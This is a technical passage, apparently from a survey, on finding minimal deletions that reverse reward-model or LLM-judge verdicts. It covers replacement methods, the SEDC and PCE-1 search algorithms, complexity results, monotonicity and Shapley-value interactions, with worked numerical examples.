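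Hooker and colleagues ran a test on artificial data in which 4 of 16 features carried information, and removed the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the useless features look important. With retraining, accuracy fell only once they started removing the informative features.

The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that retraining produces a different network. For a reward model, this procedure would mean removing every citation from the preference data and training again. The result would show whether citations help to predict annotators' choices, but not whether the existing reward model used the citation in one particular response, because another model might use other clues to reach the same scores.

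### The out-of-distribution argument

In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argued that the usual objection to unfamiliar inputs is too weak. They wrote that when replacing part of the input changes a fixed model's output, the replacement undoubtedly caused the change. Another model that had seen such inputs in training might have reacted differently.

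Hase and colleagues' own objection is that readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the output on unfamiliar inputs depends largely on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always produces the same input, a lone mask token, which never appeared in the training data. Every explanation therefore compares the word's score with one that the model never learned.

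They then tested five replacements on BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, removing a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. They assumed that a model loses less accuracy when the edited text is more familiar to it. Blocking attention and inserting mask tokens did best. Plain deletion was up to 4.7 percentage points worse, and setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse. Averaging over sampled text was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because sampled words should look the most natural. Accuracy may be an unfair test of sampling, though, because a fluent filler such as "not" can reverse the meaning, and the model is then right to change its answer.

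The proposed remedy is to include gapped texts in training. Each example appeared twice in its batch, once whole and once with most of its tokens removed, with the same label both times. This raised the models' accuracy on gapped text by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between replacements, but lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points.

Retraining models on text with deletions also made explanations harder to find. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Hase and colleagues searched at random for deletions that would lower the model's confidence. The best deletions lowered it by an average of 55.8 points for ordinary models but only 31.6 for retrained ones. They take the difference as a sign that unfamiliar text makes confidence easier to push up or down. Part of the difference may also arise because a model trained on text with deletions can learn to rely on whatever evidence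 remains. Either way, a program that searches for the fewest deletions will tend to select those that work by making the text unfamiliar.

This remedy does not transfer easily to reward models. An annotator who preferred a complete response might not prefer it with four fifths of its words missing, so the old label may be wrong. Retraining also changes the model, so a developer who wants to explain the reward model already in use would be explaining a different one.

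### Tests on larger language models

Basu and Chakraborty compared deleting tokens with replacing them with tokens from other texts, using seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters. In both cases, they kept the 20% of tokens that an attribution method had marked as important. They then counted how often these tokens preserved the prediction better than an equally large random set did. In one example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" has a positive score of 0.78. The score falls to 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" are kept, and to 0.61 when the other words are replaced to make "gorgeous a seductive an".

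For Llama 3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the marked tokens beat random ones 86.4% of the time under deletion but only 42.6% under replacement, so the same explanation would have been judged good with one method and worse than chance with the other. For Qwen 2.5 on the same task, the figures were 77.3% and 77.5%. The median disagreement on short texts was only 1.7 points, and the two methods disagreed about whether a result was good or poor in only 5 of 28 comparisons. These tests removed four fifths of each text, whereas a counterfactual explanation usually removes a few words, so it should do less damage.

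Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure damage by how far it shifts a model's outputs as a whole. If $q$ is the distribution of predicted classes on intact inputs and $q'$ the distribution after random removals, the missingness bias is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q' \,\|\, q) = \sum_c q'(c)\,\ln\frac{q'(c)}{q(c)}$$

Suppose a judge passes half of all responses, but blanking out random words lowers this to a fifth. The bias is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5)+0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)\approx 0.19$. A bias of zero means that the overall proportions of passes and fails did not change.

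For text, they replaced words in medical exam questions with the string UNKWORDS and gave the questions to Llama 3.1 8B. To correct the bias, they left the model unchanged and fitted a linear adjustment to its output scores, so that predictions on damaged inputs would match those on intact ones. The bias grows with the share of words removed, and separate adjustments for different shares worked better than a single one. This takes little compute and requires only the output scores. But the adjustment treats every change of prediction as an error. If half of the words in a medical question are missing, some of the answers ought to change, so the adjustment may hide real effects of content along with the effects of the damage.

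The best way to remove part of an image may not be the best way to remove part of a text. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out part of a picture pushed predictions towards unrelated classes, and that dropping the corresponding tokens instead reduced the problem. In Hase and colleagues' tests on text, dropping tokens did worse than masking them.

### How much the reference changes the answer

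Mohammadi's study makes it possible to directly compare the effect of the replacement with the effect of the unit. Each prompt describes two options, such as a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. The model must reply with the letter A or B, much like a pairwise judge. The current version of the study tests Qwen 3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer and two sizes of Gemma 4 on flights, hotels and smartphones, with 16 questions for each.

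Mohammadi divided a flight prompt into 49 units, nearly all of them single words, and replaced absent words with underscores. He then divided the model's preference among the units by their Shapley values. If $\phi_i$ is the value of unit $i$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of the two prices and two travel times, their share of the credit is

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i\in\mathcal{A}}|\phi_i|}{\sum_{i}|\phi_i|}$$

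He calls this the attribute share, which would be 8.2% if all 49 units had equal credit. Its median over the flight questions ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B, so most of the credit went to the question's wording, labels and instructions.

For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1% when underscores replaced absent words and 24.6% when empty strings did. With random tokens, it was between 19.4% and 23.3%. Mohammadi concludes that the placeholder barely affects the share, which is fair for this one model. The values for individual words were less stable. Of the 784 values across the 16 questions, 228 (29%) changed sign between underscores and empty strings, so the same word favoured flight A under one replacement and flight B under the other. Some of these values were probably close to zero, where a change of sign means little. Even so, a stable share does not guarantee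 that the explanation of a single verdict would stay the same under a different replacement.

The choice of units mattered much more. Using the same model and prompts, Mohammadi grouped the words into ten spans, such as "costs" together with the price, and the median share rose from 19.1% to 40.8%. It rose to 64.7% when each of the four values was a separate unit and all the other words were merged into one. When a price shares a unit with other words, their credit is counted as part of the price's, and words in a merged unit that favour opposite flights cancel out. A figure for how much the content counted can't be interpreted without a description of the units.

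### Length, formatting and coherence

Deletion also changes properties that a scorer may reward in their own right, most obviously length. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many attribution tools insert a placeholder to keep the length or the tokenization stable. Stable length may have mattered in Basu and Chakraborty's tests on long film reviews, where the marked tokens for Llama 3.2 beat random ones 71.3% of the time under deletion and 91.8% under replacement, the reverse of the usual pattern on short texts. They suspect that cutting a long review to a fifth of its length degrades it severely, while replacement keeps the length natural.

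Replacing a sentence with filler of equal length can separate the effect of length from that of content. Suppose a response scores 3.0 and its rival 2.3. Deleting a sentence with a citation lowers the response's score to 2.1 and reverses the verdict. Replacing that sentence with an equally long one that restates the question lowers the score only to 2.5, so the response still wins. Losing the citation is therefore not enough to explain the reversal, because the filler has no citation and still recovers 0.4 of the 0.9 points. The other 0.5 points are only an estimate of the citation's effect, since the filler itself may lower the score. Testing several fillers would show how much this matters. Deleting random text of the same length is another control, and it belongs to the tests of faithfulness.

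Formatting can change a model's output even when the words stay the same. In one of Mohammadi's examples, five blank lines after the question lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. In another, four invisible characters raised the same probability for Muse Glimmer from 0.438 to 0.531, making the cheaper flight its more likely answer. He chose these cases to make the point, so the effects are not typical in size. But a program that deletes an item from a list can easily leave an empty line or a gap in the numbering, and it should fix these before scoring the text again.

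Coherence is harder to repair. If a response contains "Two trials tested ibuprofen. Both found it safe", deleting the first sentence leaves "Both" with nothing to refer to. A language model could rewrite the second sentence, but then the edit would change more than the unit being tested.

| Purpose | Unit | Replacement | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the part of a long response that decided a verdict | Sentence | Deletion, then a filler of equal length | Later sentences may refer to the missing one |
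| Find the words that decided a verdict | Word or optional phrase | Deletion | The shorter text may make a different claim |
| Test wording apart from meaning | Word or phrase | Neutral paraphrase | Tone and length may change too |
| Compare a word with its usual alternatives | Word | Sampled text | One filler that reverses the meaning can dominate the average |
| Spread a reward over a response for training | Token | Null embedding or blocked attention | Requires access to the model, which may not have learned to treat the null token as an absence |
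| Keep a gap visible to a judge on a provider's servers | Word | Underscore | The judge may mark the text down for having gaps |
| Check an explanation before relying on it | Same as in the original test | Two unlike replacements, such as deletion and sampled text | Disagreement shows uncertainty but not which result is right |

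## Searching for a small set of deletions that changes the verdict

Once investigators have chosen an outcome, a unit and a replacement, they can test any particular deletion, but they still have to decide which deletions to test. A 100-word response has more than $10^{30}$ combinations of words to delete, so a program can try only a tiny fraction of them.

### Testing every combination by size

The simplest search deletes each unit alone, then each pair, then each triple, and so on, rescoring the text each time. Because it tries all smaller sets first, the first set that reverses the verdict is minimum-size. If the search continues but skips every set that contains one it has already found, any later set that reverses the verdict is irreducible too. Both guarantees hold for any scorer that always gives the same text the same verdict.

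The search is difficult because there are so many possible sets of deletions. The figures in the table are calculated for a 100-word response and a reward model that scores 50 texts a second.

| Words deleted | Sets to test | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 4,950 | 99 seconds |
| 3 | 161,700 | 54 minutes |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 22 hours |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 17 days |

An LLM judge that needs ten runs per text would take ten times as long at the same speed per run. Martens and Provost thought this kind of search was practical only for very short texts, such as search queries and tweets. The smallest explanations they found for their web pages averaged more than ten words, which is far too many for such a search.

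A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether changing at most $k$ inputs can change a model's output when every input is 0 or 1. An algorithm can answer this quickly for a perceptron, which adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. For a neural network with even a few layers, the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an algorithm whose running time stays manageable on every large case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

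Barceló and colleagues allow inputs to change in either direction, which for text would mean adding words as well as deleting them. But the problem is hard even with deletion alone. Suppose a judge, which could be a small neural network, passes a response as long as it contains both words of at least one pair on a list, such as "dose" and "daily" or "dose" and "adults". To make the response fail, someone must delete at least one word from every pair. Choosing the fewest words that do this is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem and the one from which Barceló and colleagues derive their result.

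These results concern the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and many real texts are easier. If deleting one word from a 100-word text reverses the verdict, we can find that word in at most 100 tests, however complicated the model is. Still, a fast search must either give up the guarantee of finding the smallest set of deletions or rely on a special property of the scorer.

### SEDC

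Martens and Provost gave up the guarantee. Their algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), uses the scores of small deletions to decide which larger ones to try:

1. Delete each word alone and record the new score. If deleting a word changes the class, that word is an explanation. The other words become candidates.
2. Pick the candidate whose deletion moved the score furthest towards a change of class.
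3. Form every set that adds one more word to this candidate, and discard any set that contains an explanation already found.
4. Delete each remaining set and score the text. Sets that change the class are explanations, and the others become candidates.
5. Go back to step 2, at most 30 times.

To explain why response A beat response B, a program can run the same steps on A's score and count the verdict as changed when A's score falls below B's. Discarding sets in step 3, called pruning, doesn't lose any irreducible sets. For example, if deleting "hate" and "furious" is enough to change the verdict, a set that also includes "never" can't be irreducible.

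SEDC can find a three-word explanation in a 100-word response with as few as 100 + 99 + 98 = 297 tests, while a search by size might need 166,750. SEDC also keeps its old candidates, so it can return to another set if adding words to one stops helping. A plain greedy search keeps only one set, repeatedly deleting the remaining word that lowers the score most until the verdict changes.

The classifiers that Martens and Provost studied take word counts as input, so deleting a word means deleting every occurrence of it. A reward model or LLM judge takes the text in order as input, so occurrences can be deleted separately, and an investigator adapting the method has to decide whether three occurrences of "safe" in a response are one unit or three.

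Martens and Provost ran SEDC on pages their classifiers had flagged as adult content, and allowed up to 30 words per explanation. With a linear classifier, it explained 84% of the pages. The smallest explanations averaged 15.1 words, and the first one took about three seconds to find. With a nonlinear classifier, it explained 82% of the pages with an average of 11.1 words, but took almost three minutes. They traced the delay to the time the nonlinear classifier needed to score each page, so the search is likely to be slow with large language models too.

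The pages without explanations contained so much evidence for the adult class that deleting 30 words left the class unchanged. Some had many words that each counted slightly towards that class, and others had many that counted strongly. SEDC explained 90.3% of the pages that the linear classifier had flagged wrongly, compared with 76.0% of those it had flagged correctly, and the explanations for the wrongly flagged pages were shorter, averaging 9.2 words instead of 15.3. This helps developers, who will usually want to explain mistakes first.

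### Why ranking works for a linear scorer

SEDC does find a minimum-size set when the scorer is linear, meaning that each word adds a fixed amount to the score. Let $w_i$ be the amount that word $i$ adds. Deleting a set $E$ then gives

$$f(x \setminus E) = f(x) - \sum_{i \in E} w_i$$

If the words are numbered so that $w_1 \geq w_2 \geq w_3 \geq \dots$, no set of $k$ words can lower the score by more than $w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k$. So if deleting the top $k$ words doesn't change the verdict, deleting any other $k$ words won't either. SEDC deletes the top word, then the top two, then the top three, and so on. When the verdict first changes, SEDC has already ruled out every smaller set.

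Martens and Provost prove this by contradiction. They extend the result to classifiers that weight words by frequency, and to those that convert a linear score into a probability, because the conversion doesn't change the order of the scores. They offer no guarantee for nonlinear models.

In a language model, a word has no fixed $w_i$. Deleting "not" from "not safe" has a different effect if "safe" has already been deleted. The first round of SEDC measures each word's contribution while all the others are present, so the sum of several words' contributions may differ greatly from the effect of deleting those words together.

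### An example with four phrases

Suppose a response scores 2.0 and its rival scores 1.0. The response has four deletable phrases, a, b, c and d. Deleting a lowers the score by 0.4, deleting c lowers it by 0.7, and deleting b or d alone lowers it by 0.1. Deleting both b and d lowers it by 1.2, which is 1.0 more than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because they make the same point and either one is enough to get the credit. Apart from this interaction, the effects of the deletions add.

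| Deleted | Score | Does the response still win? |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.6 | Yes |
| b | 1.9 | Yes |
| c | 1.3 | Yes |
| d | 1.9 | Yes |
| a and b | 1.5 | Yes |
| a and c | 0.9 | No |
| a and d | 1.5 | Yes |
| b and c | 1.2 | Yes |
| b and d | 0.8 | No |
| c and d | 1.2 | Yes |

Greedy search first deletes c, which has the largest effect, and then tries deleting each of the other phrases along with it. Deleting a as well brings the score down to 0.9, so the search stops after seven tests and reports {a, c}. It never tries deleting b and d together, because deleting either one alone barely changed the score. A reader who saw only {a, c} would probably conclude that b and d hardly mattered.

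Testing all 4 single phrases and all 6 pairs takes ten tests and finds both {a, c} and {b, d}. There are no other irreducible sets, because any three of the phrases include one of these pairs. The two pairs tie for minimum size. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019) break such ties by choosing the set whose deletion lowers the score more. Under that rule, the better explanation is {b, d}, which greedy search missed.

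SEDC can go further than greedy search by continuing after {a, c}. Its best candidates are then {b, c} and {c, d}, which both score 1.2. If it expands {b, c}, it discards {a, b, c}, which contains a known explanation, and tests {b, c, d}, which scores 0.1. The verdict changes, so SEDC records {b, c, d} as an explanation. But that set is not irreducible, because deleting only b and d also changes the verdict. The program can detect this only by putting c back.

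### Other ways to choose the words

A program can also rank all the words once and then delete them in that order until the verdict changes. Ramon and colleagues built two such methods. LIME-C takes its ranking from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the scores of many randomly altered copies of the text. SHAP-C ranks the words by estimated Shapley values instead.

Ramon and colleagues compared LIME-C and SHAP-C with SEDC on 13 data sets of text and behavioural records, such as the films a person has watched. SEDC was usually faster, but on some inputs it took much longer, and for some nonlinear models it failed to find an explanation. LIME-C and SHAP-C had steadier running times and found reasonable explanations, though not always the best ones. SHAP-C had trouble when one class was much rarer than the other. Ramon and colleagues considered LIME-C a good alternative to SEDC.

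The four-phrase example suggests why a ranking based on random copies may succeed where single deletions fail. Suppose each phrase is missing from half of the copies, independently of the others. Half of the copies that lack b also lack d, so the average drop from deleting b is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the same holds for d. The ranking is then c (0.7), b and d (0.6 each), and a (0.4). Deleting phrases in this order reverses the verdict once b, c and d are all deleted, and restoring c leaves {b, d}. This time the search misses {a, c}.

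Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, trained a second model to choose the words. It goes through a text and decides whether to keep or erase each word, and the classifier then labels what is left. If $D$ is the set of erased words, the second model receives a training reward of

$$\frac{1}{|D|} \quad \text{if the label changes, and 0 otherwise}$$

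Reversing a label with two deletions therefore earns 0.5, and reversing it with four earns 0.25. Another term penalises switching between keeping and erasing within a sentence, which encourages the model to erase whole phrases. The classifier stays fixed throughout.

This reward trades off the number of words deleted against the success rate, so maximizing it isn't quite the same as finding the smallest set that works. A model that always changes the verdict by deleting four words gets an average reward of 0.25, the same as a model that deletes two words and succeeds half the time. The first model is clearly more useful for explaining a single verdict because it is reliable.

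Li and colleagues tested the method on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words. The classifiers predicted a rating from 1 to 5 for one aspect of the hotel, such as its rooms or location. For each aspect, they chose 50,000 reviews in which its rating differed most from the others, because a guest who likes the rooms often likes everything else. In the examples they show, the erased words mostly express an opinion about the aspect being rated.

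Li and colleagues compared two kinds of classifier, a memory network and a recurrent network that processes the review in both directions. The method erased more words for the recurrent network and sometimes removed comments about other aspects, which they took as a sign that the memory network was better. That inference seems too quick, because the model that chooses the deletions works from the classifier's internal representations and may have learned to search one classifier less well than the other. Li and colleagues also show only a few reviews and don't compare the erased sets with the smallest possible ones, so it is hard to tell how good the search was.

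Training a model to erase words makes more sense for explaining thousands of verdicts from the same scorer than for explaining a single disputed one, because the trained model can be reused for every verdict. The training also requires access to the scorer's internals.

### Restoring units and monotonicity

None of these faster searches guarantees an irreducible set, so it helps to try restoring the deleted units afterwards. The program puts the units back one at a time and scores the text after each. It keeps a unit in the text if the verdict is still reversed and deletes it again otherwise. For {b, c, d} in the example, restoring b gives a score of 1.2 and the response wins again, so the program deletes b again. Restoring c gives 0.8 and the response still loses, so c stays in the text. Restoring d as well gives 1.9 and the response wins, so the program deletes d again, and the final set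 of deletions is {b, d}.

Martens and Provost added a similar check to SEDC, but in their experiments it never found anything to remove. The same may not hold for a reward model, because their classifiers used word counts and could not respond to word order or grammar.

Restoring units one at a time proves that a set is irreducible only if the scorer is monotone. Here this means that once a deletion has reversed the verdict, deleting more can't change it back:

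$$\text{if } V(x \setminus E) \neq V(x) \text{ and } E \subseteq F, \text{ then } V(x \setminus F) \neq V(x)$$

Suppose deleting five units reverses the verdict, and so does deleting only some of them. With a monotone scorer, deleting more of the five, until four are deleted, keeps the verdict reversed. So if a smaller set among the five works, restoring one unit at a time will find one in at most five tests. A single pass through the units is also enough, because if restoring a unit failed earlier, it will fail again after the program has restored others.

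Without monotonicity, the check can approve a set that is far too large. For example, a response containing the warning "Do not mix bleach with vinegar" might score 2.0 while its rival scores 1.0.

| Deleted | What is left of the warning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "not", "bleach", "vinegar" | "Do mix with" | 0.7 |
| "bleach", "vinegar" | "Do not mix with" | 1.2 |
| "not", "vinegar" | "Do mix bleach with" | 1.1 |
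| "not", "bleach" | "Do mix with vinegar" | 1.3 |
| "not" | "Do mix bleach with vinegar" | −1.0 |

Deleting "not" alone makes the response lose, because it turns a warning into dangerous advice. Deleting all three words also makes it lose, but restoring any one of them makes it win again, so the set of three passes the check and appears irreducible. A search that begins with single words would find "not" immediately. It could still miss a pair that is enough on its own inside a set of four, if restoring any one of the four words makes the response win again.

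Language models are probably not monotone. Deleting a rambling aside can raise a response's score, which could restore the original verdict if an earlier deletion had only just reversed it. Li and colleagues found many words whose removal helped a sentiment classifier. One film review urged readers to "skip work to see it", and erasing "skip" made the classifier more confident in the correct label, positive.

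For a small set, an investigator can avoid the assumption by testing every smaller combination. A set of $k$ units has $2^k - 2$ smaller nonempty combinations, which means 6 tests for three units, 30 for five, and 1,022 for ten. Few people would want to read an explanation with ten separate units, so the sets worth checking are usually small enough to test in full.

An irreducible set may still not be the smallest one. Martens and Provost tried to shrink their explanations with a local search, which replaces two words of an explanation with one other word from the page, or three words with two, and checks whether the class still changes. The search shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation, so they left it out of their main experiments. It may have missed other explanations that could be shortened, because they skipped it whenever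 there were more than 5,000 combinations to try. They count 147,440 combinations for replacing three words on a page with 100 different words.

Dropping every candidate longer than the shortest explanation found so far also favours short explanations and takes less computation. When Martens and Provost added this rule to SEDC, the average number of explanations per page fell from 25 to 12 for the linear classifier, and all the remaining explanations were equally short. But the average time to find a first explanation stayed at about three seconds for the linear classifier and rose from 169 to 183 seconds for the nonlinear one.

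### Explaining prompts with PCE-1

Goethals and colleagues applied this kind of search to language models. As with the stories about a dog, they combine a classifier's labels for many outputs into one number, then look for units of the prompt whose removal moves that number across a threshold.

Their algorithm, PCE-1, first runs the unchanged prompt and stops if the number is not past the threshold, since there is no behaviour to explain. Otherwise, it replaces each unit in turn with underscores, generates new continuations and records the result. If replacing a unit moves the number across the threshold, that unit is an explanation. PCE-1 then combines the remaining units into sets and tests the smaller sets first. Among sets of the same size, it starts with those whose units had the largest effects individually. It skips any set that contains an explanation already found.

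PCE-1 is therefore closer to the exhaustive search than to SEDC. It uses the scores of single units to decide which pairs to test first, but it tests every pair before moving on to triples. Without a limit, it would find a pair like {b, d}, but the researchers set it to stop after 60 seconds or five explanations, whichever came first. It generated 10 continuations for each version of a prompt, or 100 in the toxicity study, where the behaviour is rare.

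They tested it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, in three case studies:

| Case study | Unit | Model | Average number of explanations | Average units per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political leaning | Word | Llama | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Political leaning | Word | OLMo | 4.77 | 1.04 |
| Toxicity | Word | Llama | 5.00 | 1.08 |
| Toxicity | Word | OLMo | 4.43 | 1.15 |
| Negative sentiment | Sentence | Llama | 2.47 | 2.16 |
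| Negative sentiment | Sentence | OLMo | 2.40 | 2.22 |

#### Political leaning

In the first study, the prompts were news headlines, which the models continued as articles. A classifier labelled each article as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. The researchers chose headlines that usually led to right-leaning articles and looked for words whose removal would make fewer than 5 in 10 articles right-leaning.

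One headline was "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation". Each model wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. For Llama, masking "RFK" reduced the count to 3, as did masking "after" and "accusation" together. For OLMo, masking "Trump" reduced it to 0, and masking "to" reduced it to 1. This last drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but "to" seems unlikely to make an article right-leaning, so the underscore that replaced it may have caused the drop.

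To see whether the explanations applied more widely, Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared most often in explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines. They then selected 100 new headlines containing many of these words. OLMo wrote right-leaning articles for 49.8% of these headlines, compared with 38.3% of 100 random ones. The headlines' topics may explain some of this difference. But when the researchers replaced the 20 words with synonyms, such as "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the figure fell from 49.8% to 31.4%, which suggests that wording matters too. A stronger test would also have replaced other words in the same headlines, to show how much any rewording changes the result.

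#### Toxicity

For the second study, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each through both models. Most prompts never led to toxic text. To explain the prompts that did so most often, the researchers looked for words that, when masked, would bring the number of toxic outputs below 5 in 100. If a prompt's true rate is 6%, the count will fall below 5 about 28% of the time even when the masked word has no effect.

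They also tested whether the explanations could help with red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. GPT-4o-mini wrote new prompts around five words chosen at random, either from the explanations or from all the words of the most toxic prompts. OLMo's output was toxic 3.0% of the time with words from the explanations and 2.3% with words from the prompts. With 100 samples in each group and the large variation the researchers report, this difference could easily be due to chance.

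#### Negative sentiment

The third study used longer prompts that asked for a story to be continued, and it masked whole sentences. For a few prompts, PCE-1 found no explanation within its time limit.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase the sentences in the explanations to see whether OLMo's stories would become less negative. The average negative score fell from 0.39 to 0.28. Paraphrasing the same number of randomly chosen sentences lowered it to 0.31, so most of the drop didn't depend on which sentences were paraphrased. In 31.6% of cases, the random choice included a sentence from the explanation, which would make the two results more alike. Goethals and colleagues also point out that chatbots tend to rephrase text in a more positive tone.

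#### What carries over to reward models and judges

These studies edited a prompt and classified the text that a model then wrote. Explaining a reward model's score is simpler because the investigator edits the response that the model scores. A typical reward model generates no text, so it needs only one run per edit instead of 10 or 100. An LLM judge that writes a rationale before its verdict is more like the systems in these studies, with the rationale as the generated text and the verdict as its label.

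The search method applies to both. An investigator can test single units, combine the rest in order of size, and skip sets that contain a known explanation. The results carry over less easily, because the rate at which a headline leads to right-leaning articles may respond to single words more or less readily than a reward model's preference does. The average of 1.04 words in that study is therefore weak evidence of how many words it takes to reverse a preference.

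### Time limits and short explanations

The limits on PCE-1 also affect the averages. PCE-1 tests single units first, so it finds the shortest explanations first, and a search that stops early never reaches the long ones. For Llama on toxicity, the average of 5.00 explanations per prompt means that nearly every search stopped because it had found five.

Suppose a verdict has 4 irreducible explanations of one word, 10 of two words and 20 of three words. A search that stops after five explanations will report the four single words and one pair. Their average length is 1.2 words, compared with about 2.5 for all 34. Even if all five are correct, they would give the impression that single words decided the verdict.

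A time limit has the same effect. If an LLM judge gives ten verdicts a second and each edited text needs ten runs, the program can test 60 texts in a minute. For a response with 30 phrases, that covers all 30 single phrases and 30 of the 435 pairs, but none of the 4,060 triples. So when someone reports the length of explanations, it matters how many sets of each size the program tested.

Readers need the same information to interpret a search that finds nothing. Goethals and colleagues suggest that a lack of explanations can be informative, because the behaviour may be the system's default and not a response to the prompt. For example, no deletion would change the verdict of a judge that always picks the first response. But a failed search supports this conclusion only if it covered the plausible sets. After 60 seconds, the pair that would change the verdict may have been among the 405 that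 the program had not reached.

Searching in stages can reduce the number of tests. Goethals and colleagues propose first finding the sentences that matter, then searching only the words within them. Suppose a response has 120 words in 8 sentences of equal length, and deleting one sentence reverses the verdict. Testing the 8 sentences and then every single word, pair and triple in that sentence takes 583 tests, while testing every single word, pair and triple in the whole response would take 288,100.

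With this shortcut, the second stage can't find a pair of words from two different sentences, and it can also miss a single word. For example, deleting the whole warning about bleach might leave the response ahead of its rival. The program would then never test the words in that sentence, so it would miss that deleting "not" reverses the verdict.

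## Finding words that act together

Greedy search missed {b, d} because b and d interact: the effect of deleting both differs from the sum of their separate effects. Let $\text{cost}(S)=f(x)-f(x\setminus S)$ be the drop in score from deleting a set of units $S$. The interaction of units $i$ and $j$ is then

$$I(i,j)=\text{cost}(\{i,j\})-\text{cost}(\{i\})-\text{cost}(\{j\})$$

For b and d, this gives 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.0. For a and c, it gives 1.1 − 0.4 − 0.7 = 0, so they do not interact. The set {a, c} is also a deletion set, but only because their separate effects add up to more than the margin of 1.0.

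### Redundancy, joint need and reversal

The table gives invented costs for three pairs of units, each from a different response.

| Pattern | First unit | Second unit | Cost of deleting the first | Cost of deleting the second | Cost of deleting both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | "Book ahead." | "Reserve tickets before you go." | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Joint need | "Turn left at the bank." | "Turn right at the church." | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
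| Reversal | "not" | "with alcohol" | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −4.0 |

The two sentences about tickets give the same advice, and either one is enough to earn the credit. Each has a leave-one-out score of only 0.1, which makes the advice look almost worthless, but removing both sentences lowers the response's score by 0.9 points.

The two directions are useful only together, because a visitor who has just one of them gets lost. Deleting either sentence therefore lowers the score by the full 0.8 points, the same as deleting both. The leave-one-out scores correctly show that each sentence is necessary, but adding them counts the same 0.8 points twice.

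In the third row, the advice "Do not take it with alcohol" scores 2.0. Without "not", it becomes "Do take it with alcohol" and scores −1.0. Without "with alcohol", it becomes advice not to take the medicine at all and scores 0.5. Without either, it becomes "Do take it" and scores 1.5. Deleting "not" from the full sentence therefore lowers the score by 3.0, which is the word's leave-one-out score, but deleting it after "with alcohol" has been removed raises the score by 1.0. The leave-one-out scores don't show this reversal.

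*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives a natural example of reversal from a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changed a classifier's output from positive to negative. Attribution methods that score each word separately gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores, although "fails" is positive only because "never" comes before it.

The sign of an interaction is not enough to identify the pattern. Joint need and reversal both have negative interactions in the table, and a reversal can also have a positive one, as when deleting "not" from "not recommended" raises the score. Comparing all three score changes, from deleting each word alone and both together, is safer. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) similarly tests for redundancy by checking that either unit alone nearly suffices and that the two together have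 about the same effect as the stronger one.

Interactions also depend on how one measures the outcome. Suppose a response leads its rival by 4 points, and deleting either of two unrelated phrases lowers its score by 2.5 points. Deleting both lowers it by 5, so the interaction in the score is zero. But the Bradley-Terry probability that the response wins falls from 0.98 to 0.82 after one deletion and to 0.27 after both, an interaction of 0.38. If the outcome is the verdict alone, even a and c interact, since deleting one of them changes nothing and deleting both reverses the verdict. For a reward model, the raw score is the better measure because interactions in it come from the model, not from the Bradley-Terry curve or the verdict's cut-off.

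### Shapley values of the four phrases

A leave-one-out score compares the complete text with a text that lacks one unit. A Shapley value takes other starting points into account, because it averages a unit's effect over every order of deletion. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, write this as an average over the $n!$ orders of $n$ units. In terms of costs,

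$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[\text{cost}\big(P_i^R\cup\{i\}\big)-\text{cost}\big(P_i^R\big)\Big]$$

where $R$ is an order and $P_i^R$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in it. Adding units to an empty text gives the same values as deleting them from a full one, because each order of deletion is an order of addition in reverse.

The four phrases have 24 orders, but there is no need to go through them all. Deleting a always costs 0.4 and deleting c always costs 0.7, whatever is already missing. Deleting b costs 0.1 while d is still there and 1.1 once d is gone, because b was then the only phrase left that made their shared point. In half of the orders b comes before d, and in the other half it comes after, so

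$$\phi_b=\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(1.1)=0.6$$

and d has the same value by symmetry.

| Phrase | Leave-one-out score | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.3 | 2.3 |

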